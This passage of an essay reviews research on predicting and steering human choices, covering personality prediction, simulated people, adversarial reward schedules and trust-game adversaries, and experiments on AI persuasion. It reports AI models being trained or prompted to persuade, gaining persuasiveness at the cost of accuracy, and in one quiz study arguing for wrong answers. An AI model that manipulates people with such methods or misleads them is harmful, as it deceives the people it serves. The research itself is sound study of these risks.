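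*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that people do understand their own choices. Participants made 100 choices, each between two rental homes described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers worked out the actual weights by fitting a computer model to the choices. For the average participant, the correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. In a third study, where people chose between real films, it was 0.57. Decision scientists who heard about the experiment with homes had expected a correlation of 0.44 on average, and only 3 of 147 guessed as high as 0.80.

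Morris and colleagues also paid other people to estimate the weights from all of a participant's choices. These observers were less accurate than the participants, with correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. So the participants had some private knowledge of their priorities and weren't just inferring them from their own behaviour, at least after the researchers had told them to pay attention to how they chose.

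But that advantage was over human observers. The experiment measured accuracy against a computer model of the choices, so it couldn't have shown anyone to be more accurate than the model. A company that records 100 similar choices could recover the same weights without asking the person. It is still uncertain how well this works outside the laboratory, where nobody lists the nine features that matter or arranges a hundred comparisons.

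### From Facebook likes to simulated people

The best-known attempt to read people's character from their online behaviour is *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015). The study used data from 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a personality questionnaire. A computer predicted their scores from the pages they had liked on Facebook. Its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for judgements by the volunteers' Facebook friends. According to Stanford News (2015), only spouses came close to the computer's accuracy.

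We can translate a correlation into how often the computer would correctly pick the more extraverted of two randomly chosen volunteers. If the predictions and the scores both follow bell curves, the chance of a correct answer is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. For r = 0.56, this is about 69%. A friend would be right about 66% of the time, and a coin toss 50%. The computer's well-known advantage over people's friends is therefore about three more correct answers in every hundred.

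The result also didn't show that the computer knew the volunteers better than they knew themselves, because their own answers were the standard. Youyou and colleagues came closer to testing Harari's claim when they used the personality judgements to predict other things, such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer's judgements predicted some of these outcomes better than the volunteers' own questionnaire scores did. But a questionnaire score captures only a small part of what people know about themselves. Someone who drinks heavily, for example, usually knows it, whatever their score for conscientiousness.

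Centaur, a more recent system, predicts what people will choose in psychology experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) wanted one model to cover the whole range of human behaviour, because existing theories each cover only part of it. Prospect theory, for instance, covers choices under risk but not how people learn. To build Centaur, they further trained a large language model on written records of 160 experiments, containing more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people.

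The preprint *Centaur* (2024) compares the system with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. It scores each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made, so lower is better. The specialised models scored 0.56, and Centaur scored 0.13 lower. This means the specialised models typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 57% (e to the power of -0.56), and Centaur gave it about 65%. That is a real improvement in a difficult task, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one choice.

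Centaur's input also included what the person had already done in the experiment, which made prediction easier. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) argues that predicting the next response is different from behaving like a person. If someone has pressed the left button thirty times in a row, a model that always predicts a repeat will usually be right about the next press. But if that model generated every later press itself, it would press left forever, while a real person would eventually try the other button. In tests on three tasks, Centaur predicted well but behaved differently from people when it generated all the responses itself. The preprint had reported humanlike behaviour in simulations of this kind, so how well Centaur simulates a person seems to depend on the task.

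Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly argues that a system can match what people do without doing it in the same way. This might not matter to a hacker, since a company whose model predicts that a customer is about to leave can offer her a discount even if the model doesn't explain how she thinks. The objection has more force when the hacker tries something new. Steering people often means putting them in situations unlike those in the model's training data, and a model that has only learned which events usually follow others may predict poorly there.

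Some evidence suggests that Centaur has learned things that apply more widely. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents ran experiments on participants simulated by Centaur and used the results to develop theories of how people choose. The researchers then tested these theories on data from ten human experiments that the agents hadn't seen, and report that theories developed this way can generalise to humans. The theories predicted what share of people would choose each option. A platform with millions of users could make good use of such predictions, but they don't amount to knowing any individual user.

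### Copies of particular people

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The model's answers matched the person's about 69% of the time. People who retook the survey two weeks later matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. Park and colleagues divide the first figure by the second and report that the simulations were 85% as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers.

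The 85% figure can make the interviews seem more informative than they were. If 70% of Americans give the same answer to a question, a program that predicts that answer for everyone will be right 70% of the time without any information about individuals. Simulations given only basic facts such as age, sex and race scored about 71% on the same scale, so the interviews added about 14 percentage points.

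A later paper, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (2025), tested how well such simulations tell people apart. Tianyi Peng and colleagues built a "digital twin" of each person from their answers to hundreds of earlier questions, then ran both the people and their twins through 19 new studies. Over 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was about 0.2. By the same formula as before, the twins' answers would correctly show which of two people scored higher about 56% of the time. The twins' answers also varied less than people's, which suggests that the models were partly giving answers typical of that kind of person.

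### Lives and faces

Events in people's lives are harder still to predict. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 research teams data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child. The teams used thousands of facts about each family up to the child's ninth year, and any methods they liked, to predict six outcomes at age 15. The best predictions explained about 20% of the differences between families in school grades and material hardship, and about 5% for the other outcomes, including eviction and a parent losing a job. A simple model with four well-chosen facts did almost as well.

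This result predates modern language models, and a phone company or chatbot provider has much more recent information about its users than a survey conducted every few years. Newer models and more recent data would both help. But a mother may lose her job because one of her employer's customers goes bankrupt, and no amount of data about her would reveal that in advance. A hacker who wants to exploit someone's present mood or money troubles doesn't need to predict that person's life six years ahead, so the result is mainly evidence against Harari's grander claims about algorithms choosing careers and spouses.

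A person's present feelings are hard to read from the face alone. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but on average less than 30% of the time. They also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache. Suppose a camera records someone at 1,000 moments and she is angry at 100 of them. If she scowls at 30% of the angry moments and 5% of the others, the camera records 30 angry scowls and 45 unrelated to anger. A system that treated every scowl as anger would miss 70 of her 100 angry moments and be wrong in 45 of the 75 cases it labeled as anger. It could do better if it also used her words and information about how she usually looks when she concentrates.

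### What advertisers gain from knowing a personality

Harris's account of Cambridge Analytica assumes that this kind of knowledge translates directly into influence. He told Thompson that anyone who knows a person's five main personality traits can tailor a political message perfectly to that person.

*Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz et al., 2017) tested the idea on more than 3.5 million Facebook users. Facebook didn't let advertisers target people by personality, so the researchers targeted people who had liked pages that extraverts or introverts tend to like. In one campaign, a beauty company showed each group of women two advertisements, one for extraverts that told them to dance as if nobody were watching, and one for introverts that said beauty needn't be loud. Women were about 50% more likely to buy something after seeing the advertisement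 that matched their supposed personality.

The campaign reached about 3.1 million women and produced 390 purchases, or one for every 8,000 women, so even a 50% increase gave the company almost no control over any particular woman. The comparison also overstates the benefit of personality targeting, because its baseline was mismatched advertisements, such as showing introverts an advertisement for extraverts. A company without personality data would show everyone the advertisement that worked best overall.

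Dean Eckles and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (2018). Matz and colleagues chose the audiences, but Facebook's software, which was designed to find people likely to respond, decided who in each audience saw which advertisement. If it happened to show the extraverted advertisement to the keenest shoppers among the extraverts and the other one to women who seldom buy make-up, the matching advertisement would sell more even if personality made no difference. Matz and colleagues replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their results. They may be right, but the experiment didn't randomly assign individual women to advertisements, which is the only way to settle the matter.

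The objection matters beyond this one study because it is easy to confuse predicting who will buy with predicting whom an advertisement will persuade. A platform can be very good at the first and still be poor at the second. Someone who buys a new lipstick every month is an easy customer to predict, but she would probably have bought one anyway. To influence what people buy, an advertiser has to find those who will buy only if they see the advertisement, and estimating who they are requires a randomised experiment.

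### Does a chatbot persuade better if it has personal data?

A language model can write a different message for every person, which makes personalisation much cheaper than in 2017. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that findings conflict on whether personalised messages work better. In a 2024 study, Matz and colleagues found that messages AI had tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. In the same year, Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested political messages written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Messages tailored to the reader's characteristics moved opinions by 4.8 percentage points, while untailored ones moved them by 6.2. That difference could easily be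 due to chance, so the study found no clear effect of tailoring.

Experiments with live conversations have also produced conflicting results. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a social or political question online for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received facts about the participant, such as age, education, job status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a human who lacked them. Without the facts, GPT-4's persuasiveness did not differ significantly from a human's.

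Suppose a third of people would move towards a human opponent's position. An 81% increase in the odds would raise that share to a little under half. The margin of error is wide, from 26% to 161%, which in this example would put the share between 39% and 57%. Only about 150 people debated each version of GPT-4. The gap between the two versions could also be due in good part to chance, so the fact that only one beat humans by a statistically significant margin doesn't show that personal data made the difference.

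*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports a much larger study, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to a range of models about hundreds of political issues. The researchers tried several ways of giving the models personal information and training them to use it. Personalisation increased the effect on people's opinions by less than one percentage point on average, which made it one of the weaker ways to make a chatbot more persuasive.

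Akbulut and colleagues suggest that studies in this literature conflict partly because researchers mean different things by personalisation. Sample size is probably another reason, since chance can exaggerate the results of small experiments, as it did with many of the nudges. The two teams also used different comparisons and measures. Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human opponents and reported changes in odds, while Hackenburg and colleagues compared chatbots with and without personal data on a scale from 0 to 100.

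The form of the conversation may matter more than any of this. Salvi's participants took part in a structured debate, with an opening statement, a rebuttal and a conclusion, so they had few chances to reveal anything about themselves to GPT-4. In Hackenburg's experiments, people chatted back and forth. A woman who opposes a new inheritance tax might say in her second message that she is worried about her father's farm. Even a chatbot that began with no information about her can then talk about farms. Telling it in advance that she is 45 and votes Conservative would add little, and might even mislead it, since many 45-year-old Conservatives have no family farm.

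If this explanation is right, which neither experiment tested directly, personal data is most useful to someone who has only one chance to speak, such as an advertiser or a leaflet writer. The explanation also suggests that researchers have tested a rather weak form of personalisation. Age, party and personality describe the groups a person belongs to, but don't show which arguments she has accepted before, whose advice she takes or what she tends to regret. An assistant that has talked with her every day for a year may have much of that information, and none of these experiments gave a chatbot anything comparable. Even then, the assistant would have a record only of how she responded to what it happened to say. To find out what would persuade her on a new question, its operator would still have to try something and see how she reacts.

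## Can an algorithm learn to steer a person's choices?

A program that learns by trial and error may need hundreds of thousands of attempts, more than any volunteer will sit through. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) avoided this problem by building a simulated person for the program to practise on. A hacker might attack software similarly, by searching a copy for weaknesses and then trying them on the original.

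### Practising on a simulated person

The method has three steps.

1. The researchers record people doing a simple task and train a neural network to predict each person's next choice. The network is recurrent, which means that it carries forward a running summary of the choices and rewards so far.
2. They freeze this network and train a second program, the adversary, by reinforcement learning. The adversary decides what feedback the simulated person gets, and it scores a point whenever the simulated person makes the choice the researchers want.
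3. They run the adversary on new people. The first network now only follows along, updating its summary after each choice the person makes, and the adversary uses that summary to pick the next feedback.

In the main task, people make 100 choices between two squares on a screen. After each choice they see either a smiley face, which earns them a cent, or a sad face. They never see what the other square would have paid. The researchers pick one square as the target beforehand, and the adversary has to get people to choose it as often as possible. Putting every reward on the target would make this easy, so the rules require exactly 25 rewards on each square. Written as a formula, the problem is:

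maximise E[ Σ 1(aₜ = T) ], subject to Σ rₜ(T) = Σ rₜ(N) = 25

Both sums run over the 100 trials. T is the target, N is the other square, and aₜ is the person's choice on trial t. 1(aₜ = T) is 1 if the person chose the target and 0 otherwise, so the first sum counts target choices. E means the average over many runs. rₜ(T) is 1 if a reward is waiting on the target in trial t, and rₜ(N) is the same for the other square.

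Every reward the adversary places counts toward the constraint, whether or not the person collects it. A reward on the other square doesn't lower the adversary's score when the person is choosing the target, because the person never finds out about it.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained the simulated person on data from 484 people. Their network for this task had only ten units. They then tested the adversary on 157 new people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small jobs for pay. On average these people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they had favoured neither square. The simulated person had chosen it 76.4% of the time. Part of that gap may come from differences between the people in the training data and those in the test.

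Simulations show how the adversary steered choices toward the target. In one, it began by rewarding the target continuously. Once the simulated person was choosing the target consistently, the adversary rewarded it less often to save some rewards for later, and used up the other square's rewards while that square wasn't being chosen. If the simulated person chose the other square, rewards on the target became more frequent for a few trials. In another simulation, the simulated person tended to try the other square once and then return to the target, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just after each visit, when the simulated person would miss it.

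### Equal rewards, unequal choices

A made-up player shows why this works. She has two buttons and starts with a guess that each pays half the time, so both estimates are 0.5. She presses whichever button has the higher estimate, and tosses a coin if they are equal. After each press, she moves that button's estimate halfway towards the result, which is 1 for a reward and 0 for nothing:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.5 × (result − old estimate)

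Suppose the coin sends her to the right-hand button first.

| Round | She presses | Reward waiting on | Left estimate afterwards | Right estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | neither | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Left | left | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Left | right | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Left | left | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Left | right | 0.34 | 0.25 |

If the rewards keep alternating, her estimate for the left button never falls below a third, and her estimate for the right button stays at 0.25 because she never presses it again. After nine rounds she has pressed left eight times and collected four of the eight rewards, although each button had four. She would have collected all eight if she had pressed right in rounds 3, 5, 7 and 9.

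Her conclusion is sensible, since the left button rewarded half her presses and the right button rewarded none. Her mistake is giving up on the right button after a single try. The schedule steers her by controlling the evidence she reasons from.

### Provoking mistakes and winning trust

Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method on two other tasks. In one, people watched a series of 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the shape that made up 90% of the series, but not for the rare one. The adversary could choose where the rare shapes came but not how many there were, and it couldn't see the person's responses. After training on a model of 770 people's behavior, it raised the average number of errors among 139 new people to 11.7, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random.

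The adversary increased errors by 23%, but that is only about two extra errors in 350 trials. It put more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to slip up. It couldn't save them all for the end, because people would then have had to stay alert only briefly. The analysis left out anyone who made 32 or more errors, so it can't show how the schedule affects the least attentive people.

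The other task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, the person receives 20 units of money and can invest any part of it with a trustee, played by the adversary. The experimenter triples the investment, and the trustee decides how much to pay back. The researchers trained two versions of the adversary using data from 232 people who had played with a trustee that repaid at random. One version was trained to earn as much as possible, and the other to make both players' total earnings equal.

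The version trained for profit began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people were investing, and paid back nothing in the last round. It played with 209 people and earned significantly more than either the random trustee or the fair version. The fair version played with 155 people and left a smaller gap between the two players' earnings than the others did. If someone invested 10 units, for example, it typically returned around 30% of the 30 units it received, leaving both players with about 20. The same method could therefore steer people towards opposite outcomes.

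But a trustee that repays at random is an easy baseline to beat, and repaying well at first, then keeping everything at the end, is a well-known confidence trick. The experiment shows that the adversary learned this strategy from data, but not that the adversary exploits people better than a human swindler would.

### Does a formal model beat intuition?

In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Ohad Dan and Yonatan Loewenstein (2019) ask whether mathematical models steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. They define choice engineering as the use of quantitative models to shape choices, in contrast to choice architecture, which covers nudges and relies on qualitative principles. One such principle is that first impressions count, so a choice architect might put all the rewards for the option they want chosen at the start and all the rewards for the other option at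 the end.

An engineer's search is harder because 100 trials with 25 rewards on each option allow about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible schedules. That is far too many to test on people, but a model can predict which will work best. Dan and Loewenstein simulated players who follow Q-learning, a rule much like the one in the example above, and measured how often these players chose the target. The wrong model in the table is CATIE, another account of how people choose.

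| How the schedule was designed | Fixed in advance | Adapts to each choice |
|---|---|---|
| By intuition, with the target's rewards first | 55% | not simulated |
| With the right model of the player | 64% | 70% |
| With the wrong model of the player | 53% | 52% |

The attacks work only as far as the model resembles the person. An engineer with the wrong model does slightly worse than the architect, and adapting to the player doesn't help. Dezfouli and colleagues found a similar loss when they swapped their adversaries. The one trained on Q-learners achieved only 58.1% against the simulated humans, and the one trained on simulated humans achieved 55.2% against Q-learners.

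To test the two approaches on people, Dan and Loewenstein held a competition with the same task and the same limit of 25 rewards per option. Researchers could submit a fixed schedule or a program that adapted to each choice, and the organisers tried the entries on 3,521 people. The most effective entry relied on intuition. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe their winning program in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. It led people to choose the target 69.8% of the time (d = 1.16).

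According to *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the program's designers, the idea came from watching colleagues play and hearing them repeatedly say they had worked out the logic. So the designers gave players a pattern to work out. The program rewarded every second press on the target at first, then every third, every fourth and every fifth. If a player tried the other option, the pattern paused until she committed to the target again. The program placed rewards on the other option mostly when she was unlikely to choose it, and put any left over in the final trials.

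Shani-Narkiss and colleagues take the result as evidence that people value regularity for its own sake. They may be right, but players could also have been drawn to the target because the program hid the other option's rewards, or because they earned more per press from the target. The designers acknowledge that they can't separate several possible explanations, including a dislike of uncertainty. Lewis and Duncan found that irregular rewards made slot-machine players more persistent, but they measured how long people kept playing after the rewards stopped, not which of two options people preferred.

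The competition doesn't show that intuition clearly works better than models. Among the fixed schedules, the same team's intuitive design produced a preference of about 64%, which was not significantly different from the winning entry. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, which used a model and adapted to each choice, reached 70% in the same task, almost exactly the same as the competition winner, though with different people. The intuitive program was also based on more than a hunch, since two computational neuroscientists refined it through repeated trials on their colleagues. Both approaches needed information about how people respond, collected in different ways.

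People also varied widely around the 70% average. With a d of 1.16, the standard deviation is about 17 percentage points (19.8/1.16). If people's scores followed a bell curve, about one person in eight would have chosen the target less than half the time, even though the program adapted to everything they did. The result is strong evidence for hacking in the weak sense, stronger than most of the nudge research provides, but it falls well short of reliable control over a particular person, even in a task designed to make control easy.

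### Pictures altered to fool a machine

The reward schedules work through experience built up over many trials, but another kind of attack changes a single picture. Someone who knows how an image-recognition program works can alter the pixels of an elephant photograph very slightly, and the program will label it a clock with high confidence. To a person it still looks like an elephant, perhaps with some faint noise. Researchers call these pictures adversarial images, and for years they seemed to show that machines have a weakness that people lack.

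*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that image changes designed to fool machines also slightly influence people. In the first experiment, 38 people saw each picture briefly and had to choose between two labels, such as dog and cat. When the researchers had altered a picture to push machines towards the wrong label, people chose that label more often than when the same alteration was upside down (d = 0.66). The changes were fairly large, though, and may simply have covered parts of the animal.

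Later experiments used smaller changes and let people look for as long as they liked. In one, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, for instance of an omelette. One had been altered to make a machine more likely to classify it as a cat, and the other as a truck. People were asked which version looked more like a cat or, in other blocks, more like a truck. Neither picture showed a cat or a truck, so there was no obvious answer, but people tended to pick the version altered towards the category they were asked about. Their answers changed with the question even though the pictures stayed the same, so they weren't just picking the clearer or stranger picture.

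The effect was tiny. With the faintest alteration, which changed no pixel by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, people's choices matched the machine's on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing (d = 0.18). The choices of a neural network that the researchers had not used to design the images matched on 85.3%. The alterations could tip a choice between two near-identical pictures, but people made relatively few mistakes when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them what an altered picture showed, even with changes eight times as large.

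Earlier research had shown that results of this kind depend on how the experimenter asks the question. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-examined images for which people had seemed able to guess the machine's label. One is a fluorescent orange curve that a machine labels a volcano. Volcano is an easy guess if none of the alternatives is orange or curved, so the researchers offered alternatives that shared these superficial features, such as a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge this criticism, and their design answers much of it because the altered pictures don't obviously resemble either label.

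A model of the brain can also guide the alterations. Veerabadran and colleagues describe an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who trained a network to match the responses of macaque brain cells that react to faces. They then used the network to make pictures look more like a chosen category, for example to make a human face more like a monkey's. Both people and monkeys responded to the altered pictures as the network predicted. But the changes were easy to see, so this experiment didn't show that people can be influenced by changes they don't notice.

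Veerabadran and colleagues worry that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make him look more trustworthy. They tested categories such as cats and clocks, and say it is an open question whether the method works for impressions of character. If it did, a two-point shift in a forced choice between two photographs would be a poor guide to its effect on a vote, since voters also know the politician's party and record.

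### From two squares to ordinary life

The reward schedules had much larger effects than the pictures, but they worked under conditions that rarely occur together outside a laboratory. The adversary controlled everything people could learn about the two squares, so it could hide rewards. The made-up player would have changed her mind if a friend had told her that the right-hand button was giving rewards too. In ordinary life, a shopper who always goes to the same supermarket may hear from a neighbour that another is cheaper. A delivery app that decides which restaurants' discounts each customer sees has control closer to the adversary's, as long as the customer doesn't look elsewhere.

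People also had little money at stake. In the competition, those whom the winning program hardly swayed either way collected an average of 28 rewards, compared with 24.6 for everyone else who faced it, a difference worth about three and a half cents. Few people would search carefully for a better option to gain so little, though they might when choosing a pension or a job. And nobody had a reason beforehand to prefer one square to the other, whereas most voters already have reasons for their choice.

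Adding more options makes the modelling harder as well. Data from hundreds of people choosing between two squares covers most of what can happen in that task. A conversation can go in so many directions that a simulated person would soon face situations its training data didn't cover. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small partly to limit this problem. They also suggest addressing it by testing the adversary on people, retraining the simulated person on the results, and repeating the process. They expect this would often work but didn't try it. It would be expensive in a laboratory but much cheaper for a company whose users supply new data every day.

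In one respect, the experiments made steering harder than it usually is, because the adversary had to give both squares the same number of rewards. A shop promoting its own brand, by contrast, can discount it and leave the rival at full price. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues call their 69.8% a lower bound on what their program could achieve, because they chose several of its settings arbitrarily. Better settings might well raise the figure in the same task. But the researchers also accept that the effect may shrink in more complicated surroundings, so the figure is not a lower bound for such programs outside the laboratory.

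## Are AI systems more persuasive than people, and why?

Unlike Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, a language model can argue with a stranger without first practising on a simulated person. An analysis of 121 experiments by Huang and Wang, published in 2023 before the current models, found that AI and human communicators changed attitudes and behaviour about equally (described in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*). The best evidence on newer models comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The researchers registered their plans for each experiment before collecting the data.

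### A contest with debaters and canvassers

In the first three experiments, paid online participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. A website then randomly matched each participant with a human persuader or one of several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The two exchanged typed messages, typically for about 14 minutes, and the participant rated their agreement again. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

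The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

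The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 people who had competed over four rounds to persuade strangers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten positions themselves, were paid to research them for about eight hours and could win £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations. AI did better than every group, with an effect of about 13 points. Among volunteers who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people.

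To check whether any individual could match AI, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments. The best, a debater, moved opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, about four less than AI. Their method pulls each estimate towards the group's average, because luck strongly affects the results of one person's twenty or so conversations. This could partly hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than AI's, fewer than the 16 or so that chance alone would have produced if every persuader had been exactly as good as AI.

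The rules of the chat may have favoured the AI. To keep out AI-written text, the website stopped people from pasting, and they couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. The canvassers couldn't use their voices or faces. All the persuaders were strangers to the volunteers, and a doctor or an old friend might do better than any of them. The result is strong evidence about typed conversation between strangers, which is where a chatbot should do best.

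### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could argue with the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old conversation.

After the coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be due to chance. AI's lead, measured separately within each experiment, shrank from 6.0 points before the coaching to 4.1 after.

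The researchers then tried handicapping the machine. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. A constrained version of the AI had to wait about as long as a debater and write about as little. Models don't follow word limits closely, so the researchers reset each model's target every day:

next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

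E is the intended average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already finished. If E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 words halfway through, its new target is (51 − 30)/0.5, or 42 words.

The constrained AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7. So AI's whole lead over the coached debaters came from writing more, writing faster or both. The test can't separate the two because the constraint changed both at once.

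### Why would more claims persuade?

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI's advantage comes from claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. The unconstrained AI made about 37 and the constrained one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect. They found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders after adjusting for the number of claims. The constraint also lowered people's ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were by about 12 points each, roughly twice as much as it lowered their enjoyment.

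This is good evidence that claims matter, but it is less complete than the 89% figure suggests. That figure describes 13 averages, so it doesn't explain why one volunteer changed her mind and another didn't. Some results also fit the line badly. A rise of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation, yet they tied with an AI that made about 12. They must have persuaded people more with each claim, perhaps by choosing better ones.

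The researchers give three explanations for why the number of claims predicts persuasion, and say their data can't distinguish between them. For example, a man who opposes a new railway might hear thirty claims in its favour.

- Each claim may add a little weight, so that his opinion shifts gradually as the reasons accumulate.
- Only one claim may matter to him, perhaps that the line would take lorries off the road outside his house. A persuader who makes thirty claims is more likely to hit on it than one who makes three.
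- He may not weigh the claims at all and simply conclude that a position with so much to be said for it must be sound.

Treating a large number of facts as a sign of a strong case is a heuristic that works fairly well in ordinary life, since someone who can produce thirty relevant facts about a railway has usually studied it. It no longer works when a language model can produce thirty claims for either side in seconds. A shop's "only two left" notice likewise exploits a rule that works well as long as the notice is honest.

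The 2026 experiments don't support the explanation that AI is more persuasive because it sounds more certain. AI used fewer words such as "completely" and "totally" than its human rivals and was still more persuasive. An earlier study, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), had suggested this explanation because such words accounted for part of one model's lead over people.

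### More claims and less accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a British study of nearly 77,000 people, found little benefit from personalisation. The number of claims the AI made was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. The study randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. A plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Telling the AI to imitate deep canvassing, which had worked for human canvassers in Miami, made it less persuasive than the plain instruction did.

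Training also made models more persuasive. The researchers trained one model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. A chatbot then drafted at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasiveness of freely available models by 2.3 points. It made a small model, with 8 billion parameters, at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model was associated with a gain of only 1.6 points.

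The methods that increased persuasion also tended to reduce accuracy. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that fact-checking software rated as accurate was about 13 points lower. When the researchers told the newer version to focus on facts, that share fell from 78% to 62%. This may be because a model that has to keep producing evidence runs out of good evidence and starts making inaccurate claims.

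False claims don't seem to persuade better than true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. In the 2026 contest, accurate claims alone predicted persuasion less well (R² = 0.75) than all claims together (0.89). This suggests that the inaccurate claims also had an effect, but the evidence is rough because there were only 13 groups. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied.

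In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The conversations shifted people's preferences more than video advertisements usually do. According to Nature Asia (2025), evidence about policy was more persuasive than talk of the candidates' personalities, and in all three countries the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when arguing for the right-wing candidate. Commentators writing alongside the paper noted that this happened even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful.

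Political positions are rarely simply true or false, so Liu and colleagues used quiz questions with two possible answers. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. A persuader, either a person who could earn a bonus or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No persuader | 70.2% |
| Person arguing for the right answer | 78.0% |
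| Claude arguing for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Person arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

Claude helped quiz takers more than human persuaders did when it was honest, and harmed them more when it wasn't. Its influence faded, but almost only when it was lying. Its lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each question after that. Quiz takers who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its later advice less often (60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6%). So people can learn to distrust a machine once they catch it misleading them, which is easier in a quiz than in an argument about tax policy.

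### Out of conspiracy theories and into them

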